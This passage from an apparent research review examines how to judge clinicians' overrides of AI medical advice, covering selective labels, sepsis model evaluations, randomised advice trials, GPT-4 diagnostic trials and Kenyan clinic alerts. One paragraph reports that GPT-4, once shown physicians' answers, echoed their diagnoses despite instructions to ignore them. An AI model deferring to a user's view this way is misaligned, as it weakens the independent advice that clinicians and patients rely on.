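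If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a range from 12% to 92% is too wide to show whether rejecting all the flags was better than accepting them all. Rejecting them was better if the AI was right less than half the time, and worse if it was right more than half the time.

With an action threshold of 10%, a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, and the same data support a conclusion. Even at the lower bound, acting on all 100 flags would have avoided 12 misses, worth 108 units of harm, and caused 88 false alarms, worth 88 units. The clinicians therefore rejected too many flags. This doesn't mean they should have accepted all of them, since they may have been able to tell at the time that the 20 patients they later scanned were at higher risk. The 12% is also only slightly above the threshold. With 100 flags, it has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and a hospital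 would need more than 1,000 flags with the same percentages to rule out chance.

The best remedy is to test a random sample of the unscanned patients. If 6 of 30 have the disease, about 16 of the 80 unscanned patients probably do, and the AI was right in about 28% of its rejected flags. With sampling error included, the range narrows to roughly 20% to 42%. This works well when the test is cheap and harmless, such as a second look at a stored image. A CT scan with contrast dye is much harder to justify for someone the doctor considers healthy.

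Without new tests, researchers can narrow the range only by making assumptions. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) assume a limit on how much outcomes differ between selected and unselected people with the same recorded characteristics. In the example, one might assume that an unscanned patient is at least a sixth as likely to have the disease as a scanned patient, and at most equally likely. The unscanned patients' risk then lies between 10% and 60%, so the AI was right in 20 to 60 of the 100 flags.

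The narrower range is only as reliable as the assumption behind it, so reporting the point where the conclusion would change is useful. If both kinds of error are equally bad, following the flags was better only if more than 38 of the 80 unscanned patients had the disease. A doctor who knows the hospital can judge whether so many cases are plausible without trusting any particular limit.

Many datasets record every untested patient as healthy, which treats the lower bound as the answer. Chang and Wiens (2024) study what happens when doctors test some groups of patients less than others, which they call disparate censorship. Suppose the AI was right in 30% of the rejected flags in each of two groups, and doctors later test half of the sick patients in one group and a fifth in the other. In the records, the AI will appear to have been right 15% of the time in the first group and 6% in the second.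 A hospital might conclude that overrides were safer in the second group, when its doctors had only found fewer of their own mistakes there. Chang and Wiens propose a training method that corrects for these gaps in testing, and it reduced the bias in synthetic data, where the researchers knew the right answers.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests using experts' consistent decisions to make up for some of the missing outcomes. That may help train an AI, but it is less useful for judging overrides, because doctors who consistently reject a certain kind of flag may be consistently wrong.

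### High-risk patients sent home without a heart test

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found another way to learn about untested patients. They trained a model to predict heart attacks from emergency patients' records, then looked for cases where doctors' testing decisions didn't match the predicted risk. The doctors hadn't seen the predictions, so these weren't overrides, but they raise the same question of whether the doctors knew something that wasn't in the records or made a mistake.

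For patients who had a test, the result helps show whether the doctor or the model was right. Doctors tested many patients with a low predicted risk, and these patients didn't benefit. For untested patients, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what happened after the visit. Many of those with a high predicted risk went on to have serious heart problems or die. These later events can partly substitute for the missing test, because a missed heart attack often becomes apparent later.

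The doctors may have had good reasons to leave these patients untested. Some patients may have been too frail for the treatment that would follow, for example, which would also have made them more likely to die. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore compared patients across emergency shifts, because doctors test more patients on some shifts than on others. Patients don't choose a shift based on how willing its doctors are to test, so those who arrive on different shifts should be similar. This comparison supported the conclusion that doctors were testing too few high-risk patients.

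The doctors were thus testing some patients who didn't need it and failing to test others who did. A simple preference for more or fewer tests can't easily explain that. The study suggests that doctors relied on too simple a picture of risk and gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. In the terms used for reliance, much of the loss came from choosing the wrong patients. If a hospital only raised or lowered its testing rate, it would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

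The method depends on the disease becoming apparent soon, so it would work less well for a slow-growing cancer, which might surface years later or never. The shift comparison also describes high-risk patients on average, so it can't show whether a particular doctor was wrong about a particular patient.

### Comparing clinicians who see similar patients

*Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) compares radiologists who look for pneumonia. When chance largely determines which radiologist reads which X-ray, each radiologist should see about the same share of sick patients. Researchers can then compare the radiologists without knowing whether every patient had pneumonia.

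These invented figures for two radiologists show how.

| Per 1,000 patients | Radiologist X | Radiologist Y |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed with pneumonia | 100 | 150 |
| Not diagnosed, but later found to have it | 20 | 30 |

Both radiologists had the same number of sick patients, and Y missed 10 more of them than X, so Y correctly diagnosed 10 fewer. Y also made 50 more diagnoses in total, so Y must have raised 60 more false alarms, which we can work out without checking which of the 250 diagnoses were right.

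If Y were as skilled as X and only more cautious, Y should have missed fewer cases. The real radiologists followed the pattern in the table, which differences in caution alone can't produce. *Selection with Skills*, Chan's early summary of the project, reports that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also had a higher rate of disease among the patients they cleared.

The 2019 version of Chan and colleagues' paper estimates that skill explains 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research says that the data cover more than 4 million potential cases and that skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed diagnoses. Less skilled radiologists also diagnosed more readily, which Chan and colleagues consider sensible. If a miss is worse than a false alarm, someone who is less able to tell which patients are ill should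 err on the side of diagnosis. Two clinicians with the same values can therefore have different optimal override rates, and a hospital that sets one target for everyone will make some clinicians' decisions worse.

A hospital could compare clinicians who often override the same AI with clinicians who rarely do. If patients are assigned to them by chance, and the frequent overriders miss more disease and raise at least as many false alarms, they are making worse decisions overall. But the overrides may not be the cause, because those clinicians may also be weaker on cases where the AI is no help. Chan and colleagues warn that studies which treat assignment to a decision-maker as a natural experiment can give highly misleading results if they ignore differences in skill. The comparison also misses sick patients whose disease is never detected, or is detected at another hospital.

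*The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (2016) similarly separates a doctor's tendency to order diagnostic imaging for any given patient from the benefit that the doctor's patients stand to gain. A doctor whose scans find little may be testing too many people or may have patients who need fewer scans, and it is impossible to tell which from the raw yield alone.

Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) applies a less demanding standard by testing whether any reasonable preferences and private information could explain a person's decisions. Suppose an AI is right in at least 30% of the flags a clinician rejects for one type of patient, whatever the missing tests would show, but in at most 10% of the flags the same clinician accepts for another type. No single risk threshold for acting on a flag fits both choices, so the clinician is misjudging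 the risk of at least one type. This conclusion holds only if the same error is equally serious for both types of patient. Rambachan applied his test to bail decisions in New York City and estimated that at least 20% of judges made such mistakes.

### When treatment prevents the predicted outcome

Even complete follow-up can give the wrong answer, because successful treatment removes the evidence that the warning was right. Suppose an AI warns that 100 patients will deteriorate. Without treatment, 40 of them would, but treatment prevents 30 of those 40 cases. If clinicians treat all 100 patients, only 10 deteriorate, and the AI appears to have been wrong about 90 patients when it was wrong about 60.

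The AI's record therefore looks worst where clinicians trust it most and treat patients effectively. Suppose clinicians act on half the warnings, chosen at random. About 10% of the accepted warnings and 40% of the rejected ones will appear correct. An auditor could conclude that the clinicians tend to reject correct warnings and follow false ones, even though they chose at random.

To avoid this, one has to judge each decision by what would have happened without treatment, which nobody can observe in a treated patient. A hospital can record the AI's predictions for a while without showing them to anyone, so that they can't change treatment. But clinicians still treat the patients they are worried about, and nobody can observe what would have happened to those patients without treatment.

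### Randomising whether clinicians see the advice

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show how much researchers can learn by giving decision-makers the AI's advice in a random selection of cases. Their experiment concerned bail, but the method works the same way for treatment decisions. A miss is then an untreated patient who has the bad outcome, and an unnecessary treatment is one given to a patient who would have stayed well without it.

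These invented results come from a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm.

| | Clinician alone | Clinician sees the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated, became seriously ill | 40 | 25 |
| Untreated, stayed well | 700 | 650 |
| Treated | 260 | 325 |

We can count the misses, which the advice reduced by 15, but we can't tell which of the treated patients were treated unnecessarily. Randomisation means that both arms contain about the same number of people who would stay well without treatment, so if 50 fewer of them went untreated in the second arm, 50 more must have been treated. We therefore know the increase in unnecessary treatments, but not the total in either arm. The same reasoning revealed radiologist Y's extra false alarms.

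With ℓ for the harm of an unnecessary treatment relative to a miss, the general formula is:

Change in harm = change in misses − ℓ × change in untreated patients who stayed well

If the two errors are equally bad, the advice did harm, because it prevented 15 misses but added 50 unnecessary treatments. If a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the advice helped. Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest reporting the range of relative weights on the two errors for which the data support each option, so that researchers don't have to choose a single weight.

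The trial never lets the AI decide alone, so it can't fully show how well the AI would perform. But the AI produces advice for every patient, even when the clinician doesn't see it. In the arm without visible advice, the results might look like this.

| AI's hidden advice | Clinician treated | Untreated, became ill | Untreated, stayed well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 180 | 25 | 115 |
| Don't treat | 80 | 15 | 585 |

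Only the disagreements affect the comparison. The AI would have treated 140 patients whom the clinician left untreated. The AI was right in 25 of these cases and the clinician in the other 115. The clinician treated 80 patients whom the AI would have left untreated, and nobody knows how many of them needed treatment. If none did, the AI alone would have made 10 more errors than the clinician. If all of them did, it would have made 170 more.

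The other arm can narrow this range because clinicians there leave more of the AI's "don't treat" patients untreated, which shows what happens to more of them without treatment. Suppose 20 of these untreated patients become ill and 610 stay well. The first arm should contain about the same mix of patients, so between 5 and 55 of the 80 treated patients needed treatment. The AI alone would then have made 20 to 120 more errors than the clinician.

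If a miss and an unnecessary treatment are equally bad, the clinician therefore did better whatever the missing outcomes were. If a miss is nine times as bad, the AI alone could have caused anywhere from 140 fewer units of harm than the clinician to 360 more. As with the rejected flags, whether the incomplete data are enough to tell who did better depends on how much worse a miss is considered to be than an unnecessary treatment.

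In the bail experiment, judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, decided whether to release arrested people without a deposit or require cash bail. A simple risk tool made a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it only in a random selection of cases. Judges' decisions differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of the 943 cases where they couldn't see it and 24.5% of the 948 where they could.

Anyone looking only at a log of the second group's decisions would find an override rate of 24.5%. But judges in the first group disagreed with the tool at a similar rate without seeing its recommendations. If seeing a recommendation never pushed a judge away from it, judges in the second group switched to the tool's answer in about 19% of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. A hospital could estimate its clinicians' average reliance level in the same way, without asking them for provisional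 decisions.

Following the tool more often didn't make the judges' decisions more accurate. The tool alone would have made more errors than the judges when predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have done neither. So low reliance on this tool wasn't evidence of underuse.

The method's assumptions are harder to defend in a hospital. The advice must affect the outcome only through the recorded decision. If a clinician sees a warning and withholds treatment but checks on the patient every hour, any benefit from those checks may be counted as luck. Cases must also not influence each other, but a radiologist who sees the AI's answer for half of her patients may learn from it and read the other half differently. Randomising whole hospitals would reduce that problem but require many hospitals.

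Ben-Michael and colleagues also acknowledge that they judge decisions only by what would happen without the intervention. Treating a patient who would die either way counts as correct, so clinicians and AI can get credit for treatments that did no good. Distinguishing these patients from those whom treatment would save requires stronger assumptions.

### Sepsis labels that clinicians help to create

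In sepsis, clinicians' own suspicions can affect both the AI's predictions and the standard used to check them. For instance, the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model used antibiotics as an input. A patient who has just started antibiotics is more likely to have sepsis, but the doctor who prescribed them already knows that.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of a sepsis prediction model's accuracy remained when they excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to act. They used data from 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, including 3,766 with sepsis. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as the first sign that someone suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for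 sepsis.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. (*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* presents the AUC values as percentages of patients identified, but the actual percentages are in the third column.) In the last row, 5% of the flagged patients had sepsis, the same percentage as among all patients. Clinicians who dismissed alerts this early lost no information, and those who dismissed late alerts had often already started treatment, so counting either dismissal as a rejection of good advice would be misleading.

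Some of the fall has other causes. The model has less data early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15, so more than half of that drop may reflect how hard early prediction is.

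The way they scored each stay may also have lowered the model's AUC. They used the highest score before the cut-off. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while those with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours. A longer stay gives a patient without sepsis more chances to reach a high score, which could help explain an AUC below 0.5.

Epic has since replaced the model, and the second version does much better on this test. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC was 0.82–0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and 0.80–0.90 for those made before clinicians showed any suspicion of sepsis. The old model's results are therefore a poor guide to whether clinicians should reject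 the new one's alerts. However, most of the new alerts are still false. At a setting that caught 60% of cases, only 13–26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

These hospitals were using the alerts while Wong's team evaluated them, which can make the AI look right because the sepsis label depends on what the clinician decided. The study used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of organ failure and a suspected infection. An infection counts as suspected if someone ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. If a doctor does both because of an alert, the alert has helped create the label that marks it as correct. If a doctor dismisses the alert and never treats the patient, no sepsis appears in the record, even if the patient had it.

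Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They point out that the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change when the hospitals introduced the new model, and that the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. This makes a large distortion less likely. A steady rate could still hide changes in which patients received the label, and the old alerts may have influenced the labels too.

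Running the model silently, so that no clinician sees its scores, removes the AI's influence. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this with the second version of Epic's model for 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. By the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUC was 0.89, and it didn't fall when they excluded predictions made after an order for blood cultures or antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they excluded predictions made after the first lactate test. Another measure of accuracy, which depends on how common sepsis is, improved, so the mix of patients had probably changed as well. A silent test still can't keep clinicians' suspicions out of a definition that includes their own orders.

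The definition matters a great deal in its own right. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 |

More than twice as many visits count as sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition as under the SEP-1 definition, so a clinician who rejects an alert can be wrong by one definition and right by the other for the same patient. Researchers studying overrides should at least repeat their calculation with each definition, and choose the main one before looking at the results.

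Many sepsis alerts that count as early may arrive after a good clinician would have acted. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, the 153 clinicians surveyed read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At one typical setting, the alerts in Dutta's study came a median of 3.4 hours before that point. The true gap between clinicians and alerts is probably smaller, because people may recognise sepsis sooner in a written case than on a busy ward.

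The unit of analysis can change the result as much as the definition. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 using each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when every prediction was judged separately. The share of positive predictions that were right fell from 14.5% to 4%. A clinician responds to one alert at a time, so the benchmark for overriding a single alert should come from the prediction-level analysis.

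### Rare outcomes and easier substitutes

Many of these disputes over labels would disappear if researchers simply compared how many patients died with and without the AI. A death needs no expert panel. The trouble is the number of patients required. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level, the number in each arm is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

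Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients who die in the two arms. If the AI reduces mortality from 10% to 9.5%, each arm needs about 55,000 patients. Halving the benefit roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, because the formula divides by the square of p₁ − p₂.

Lowering overall mortality by even half a percentage point would be a remarkable achievement for most decision support. If the advice changes the treatment of one patient in 20, it would have to save one in ten of those patients to have that effect. A trial that finds no difference in deaths may therefore not show whether clinicians should have followed the AI or ignored it.

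Researchers often measure a step in care instead of mortality, such as how soon patients receive antibiotics. Detecting a rise from 60% to 68% in the share treated within an hour, as in the Thai sepsis trial, takes about 560 patients per arm, roughly a hundredth of the number needed to detect a difference in mortality.

But faster treatment helps only if it saves lives, and the evidence for that is usually weaker. Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour of delay in treating sepsis was associated with 4% higher mortality. If the delay causes those deaths, an alert that leads to treatment an hour earlier would reduce mortality from 10% to about 9.6%. A trial would need about 87,000 patients per arm to confirm this directly. The benefit could be much smaller if the association arises because sicker or harder-to-diagnose patients wait longer.

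Bad decisions can also score well on process measures. A hospital that gives antibiotics to everyone the AI flags will treat its septic patients faster, but it will also treat many people who have no infection. Researchers should also count the antibiotics given to patients without sepsis, although this again requires determining who really had it.

A trial could enroll fewer patients by including only cases of disagreement. Suppose the clinician and the AI disagree about one patient in ten, and all of the half-point reduction in deaths comes from these patients. Their mortality then falls by five points. If it falls from 20% to 15%, the trial needs about 900 of these patients per arm. It would screen about 9,000 patients per arm to find them, instead of enrolling 55,000.

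In such a trial, clinicians would have to record a decision before the computer randomly reveals or withholds the AI's answer. The hospital would also have to withhold some warnings that contradict what the clinician has just decided. Withholding them is easiest to defend when the AI is new and nobody knows whether it or the clinician is more often right. After years of using the alerts, doctors may no longer be willing to switch them off for half their patients.

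## Do the benchmarks carry over to language models that give open-ended advice?

Reliance is easy to measure when the AI's answer is "clot" or "no clot". A language model may instead list five possible diagnoses, the evidence for each and seven next steps, and a clinician can adopt one diagnosis, skip the tests and ask a follow-up question about the rest. The benchmark still makes sense, because a rational decision-maker could make the best use of such a reply. But to calculate it, researchers must first settle several things that they can take for granted when the answer is yes or no.

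### What counts as following the advice

In a hypothetical case, a clinician sees a breathless patient, lists pneumonia, heart failure and asthma as possible diagnoses, and considers pneumonia most likely. The model lists pulmonary embolism, pneumonia and heart failure, in that order, and recommends a CT scan. The clinician replaces asthma with pulmonary embolism, still considers pneumonia most likely, and doesn't order the scan.

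If researchers compare the two lists, the reliance level is 100%, because the clinician adopted the only new diagnosis. If they compare the leading diagnoses, it is 0%. If they count the list, the leading diagnosis and the scan as three separate disagreements, it is 33%. Researchers therefore have to choose what counts as a disagreement before they see the data. The best choice is probably a decision that affects the patient, such as the leading diagnosis or the next test. They also need a rule for partial adoption, which was the most common response to serious alerts in the Kenyan trial.

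To apply the benchmarks, researchers need both the clinician's unaided answer and the reply the clinician read. An image-reading AI usually gives one output per scan, but a chatbot's reply depends on what the clinician types, and the same text can produce different replies. Researchers therefore can't look up the AI's answer to a case afterwards and have to save and score each reply.

Scoring is also harder, because an open question can have several good answers. Graders usually use a rubric, a list of criteria each worth a set number of points. How serious an omission looks then depends on how many points the rubric assigns to what was left out.

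### Two trials with the same six cases

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a study from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal resources, such as Google and medical reference sites, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

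Every physician in the GPT-4 group whose transcript survived had used the model, so non-use can't explain why the group scored lower than GPT-4 alone. The rubric might explain some of the gap. Of its 19 points, 3 were for plausible diagnoses, 12 for the findings for and against them, 2 for the final diagnosis and 2 for the next steps. A physician who left out the findings against two of the three diagnoses lost 4 points, or 21%, even if every decision about the patient was right. That is more than the whole gap. A busy physician may skip boxes that seem too obvious to fill in, which a language model rarely does.

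In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same cases and scoring scheme a year later with 70 physicians. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, then compare its answers with the physician's and comment on the differences. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, pasted the case and their answers into the chat, and then kept or revised those answers.

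| | Goh and colleagues (median) | Everett and colleagues (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 74% | 75% |
| Physicians with AI | 76% | 85% if the AI went first, 82% if the physician did |
| AI alone | 92% | 87% |

The second trial's abstract reports means for the physicians but gives 90% for AI alone, which is apparently the median of 89.5%. The difference in means between AI alone and physicians with AI was only 2 points when the AI went first and 5 when the physician did, and the trial found no significant difference between the two groups.

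Everett and colleagues credit the tool's design for the improvement since the first trial. That is plausible, but their physicians were also more used to the technology. About 39% used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the first trial. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) also cautions that many participants in studies where AI alone performed better had never used an advanced system. Whatever the cause of the improvement, the gap seen in 2023 was not an inevitable result of involving a physician.

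The data from the group that answered first are the closest to what we need to calculate reliance, because they include the physicians' unaided answers. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps, which were worth 4 points, rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. (These add up to 147, one more than the number of cases.) Physicians gained 102 points in total and lost 13, so their revisions did far more good than harm. But we can't tell how many good suggestions they turned down without knowing how often the AI's reply differed from their first answer.

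A further problem arises only when the AI reads what the clinician writes, because the clinician's answers may influence its advice. In the cases Everett and colleagues checked, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's first diagnoses in 14 of 29 cases (48%) when it had seen the physician's answers, and in 1 of 29 when it had not. The physician's answers seem to have influenced the AI even though it had instructions to ignore them.

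An AI that repeats the clinician's opinion disagrees less often, and its agreement is weaker evidence that the clinician is right. The 87% score for AI alone came from the group where the AI answered first. Physicians who answered before the AI may have received worse advice, so they might not have reached 87% even by accepting all of it. This could be one reason the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Another could be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, which would help only as long as the AI was usually right. Researchers can still record the unaided answer, but they should keep it out of the chat until the model has replied.

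### What the gap between AI alone and clinician with AI contains

Goh and colleagues obtained the 92% score for GPT-4 alone with a detailed prompt that they refined over several rounds and ran three times. The physicians wrote their own questions, without training. If, for example, the replies they received would have scored 84%, half of the 16-point gap would come from the questions, and even a physician who copied out every reply would have scored 8 points below GPT-4 alone.

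The other 8 points would include good advice that physicians rejected, advice they never noticed in a long reply, and advice they accepted but didn't write down. Only rejected advice is evidence of underuse, and only if a well-informed physician would have accepted it at the time. Scoring the replies in the trial's saved transcripts could show how large each part was.

The gap shows that physicians would have scored higher on these cases if they had submitted the answers the model gave to the researchers' prompt, so they fell below the baseline of the earlier calculation. They might have trusted the AI too little, trusted it in the wrong cases or asked it poor questions, and each problem needs a different remedy.

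Finding no gap between physicians and the model is just as ambiguous. Physicians who score the same as the model may have copied it. If they knew anything useful that the model didn't, making the best use of their knowledge and the model's advice would have produced a higher score.

### Serious alerts in the Kenyan clinics

Penda Health's AI Consult avoids some of these problems because clinicians don't have to ask it anything. In the automatic version that Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, GPT-4o reviews everything entered so far whenever a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications. A green tick means it found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can then leave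 the record as it is. If they change it, the model checks it again.

From January to April 2025, Penda randomly chose about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to receive the alerts. For the others, the software ran silently and stored the alerts they would have seen. The two groups saw 39,579 patients, although the abstract gives 39,849. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff took part in the analysis.

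Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one section was still red. At first this share was 35–40% whether or not clinicians saw the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, appointed clinicians to coach their colleagues and showed each clinician how they ranked. The share fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

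These rates count all visits, including those that never had a red alert, so they aren't override rates. By the end of the study, about 35% of visits in the alert group began with a red result in some section. If every visit that ended red had also begun red, clinicians left a serious alert unresolved in about 57% of the visits that began with one. The same calculation gives 80–89% for the silent group, which provides a comparison that most hospital logs lack. The other 11–20% cleared without anyone seeing an alert, presumably because clinicians corrected or completed the record themselves.

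To find out whether the unresolved alerts mattered, 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a sample of records without knowing which clinicians had seen alerts. The table shows the share of visits in which the physicians found a clinically meaningful error. The first two columns are calculated from the published reductions and cover the main study period, after coaching began.

| Part of the visit | Clinicians without alerts | Clinicians with alerts | Last check red | Last check yellow | Last check green |
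|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 68% | 54% | 34% |

When clinicians left a red alert about treatment unresolved, the raters usually found a treatment error. For diagnosis, they found an error in fewer than half of the red cases, and for tests, the alert's colour made no difference to how often they found one. Leaving some red alerts about tests unresolved may therefore have done no harm. Yet Penda encouraged clinicians to leave fewer red alerts unresolved, and by the end the best-ranked tenth left none. A target of zero makes sense only if the optimal override rate is zero, which these ratings don't support.

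A clinician can also clear an alert by writing a fuller note, without changing the patient's care. By the end, notes in the alert group were longer, at about 600 characters compared with 490. The raters saw only the record, so better notes could account for part of the fall in errors, especially in history-taking, where errors fell most. The raters also often disagreed with each other, with kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real improvement, but a shared preference for thorough notes could create a false one.

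Patients didn't report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the alert group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Their answers may also be a poor measure of treatment quality, since patients whose medication the raters judged unsuitable were less likely to seek care elsewhere.

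Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study. In six of these cases, the AI had produced an alert that might have prevented or reduced the harm, but three of the six involved clinicians in the silent group. One of the other three concerned an infant who died after several red alerts had recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues can't tell whether the clinician saw these alerts, because the pop-ups didn't yet appear reliably, so the death doesn't prove that the clinician rejected good advice.

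The later randomised trial in the same network had no coaching or incentives and found no significant difference in treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures from 2% to 1%, a very large effect for a tool that only gives advice. Their estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Experts rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians with the tool as more appropriate, but these clinicians were no better at using antibiotics correctly for fever. The trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit, so it can't show that the clinicians who ignored alerts were right to ignore them.

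### The argument for leaving the clinician out

In August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues argued in *JAMA* (*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*) that having physicians check AI's work, the usual remedy for its errors, is likely to do more harm than good soon. They claim that AI already equals or beats physicians at gathering information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They also claim that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is better than the two together. They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some areas of medicine by 2030.

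Three of the four authors have financial ties to the field. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company. His father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in Curai and was an early investor in OpenAI. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary in The Medical Republic, adds that Ezekiel Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in healthcare. These interests are a reason to check the evidence closely, but they don't show that the argument is wrong.

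Most of the evidence for the first premise comes from simulated or written cases. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the main studies. In one, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians on 302 of them. In another, which used 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system solved about four times as many as physicians did. But the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they would perform in a hospital, where they have all three. Written cases also leave out much of the work, because someone has already talked to the patient and picked out the relevant facts.

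Eric Topol, quoted by Southwick (2026) in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, objects that the claim "remains unproven" without studies of real care. The claim's proponents accept that more such studies are necessary. Their evidence does include a study of real care, a trial of a voice-based AI that adjusted insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Patients reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial is good evidence for AI in a narrow, repetitive task with a clear numerical target, but much weaker evidence for AI in diagnosis.

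### Do combinations do worse than AI alone?

The second premise rests largely on *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. It puts results from different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
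|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better than AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, for choices from a fixed set | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for open-ended tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

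The third row supports the premise. When the AI was better, people who used it did much better than people without it, but worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments, people telling fake hotel reviews from real ones were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with an AI that scored 73% by itself. In a bird identification task with the same design, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with an AI that also scored 73%.

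But these results describe an average, and the experiments varied widely. They appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before either trial with the six written cases. Only about 10% of the results concern open-ended tasks, where people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, though the difference may be due to chance. A list of diagnoses may not belong with these tasks, because it is open-ended in form but has right and wrong answers. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance.

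According to Medical Economics, the *JAMA* article also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, in which physicians with AI did not outperform AI alone. This would make it a waste of time for physicians to check the AI's output, but it doesn't show that checking harms patients.

Whether it does depends on three numbers. Let e be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the clinician corrects, and f the share of the AI's right answers that the clinician changes to wrong ones. Review reduces the number of errors if:

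e × c > (1 − e) × f

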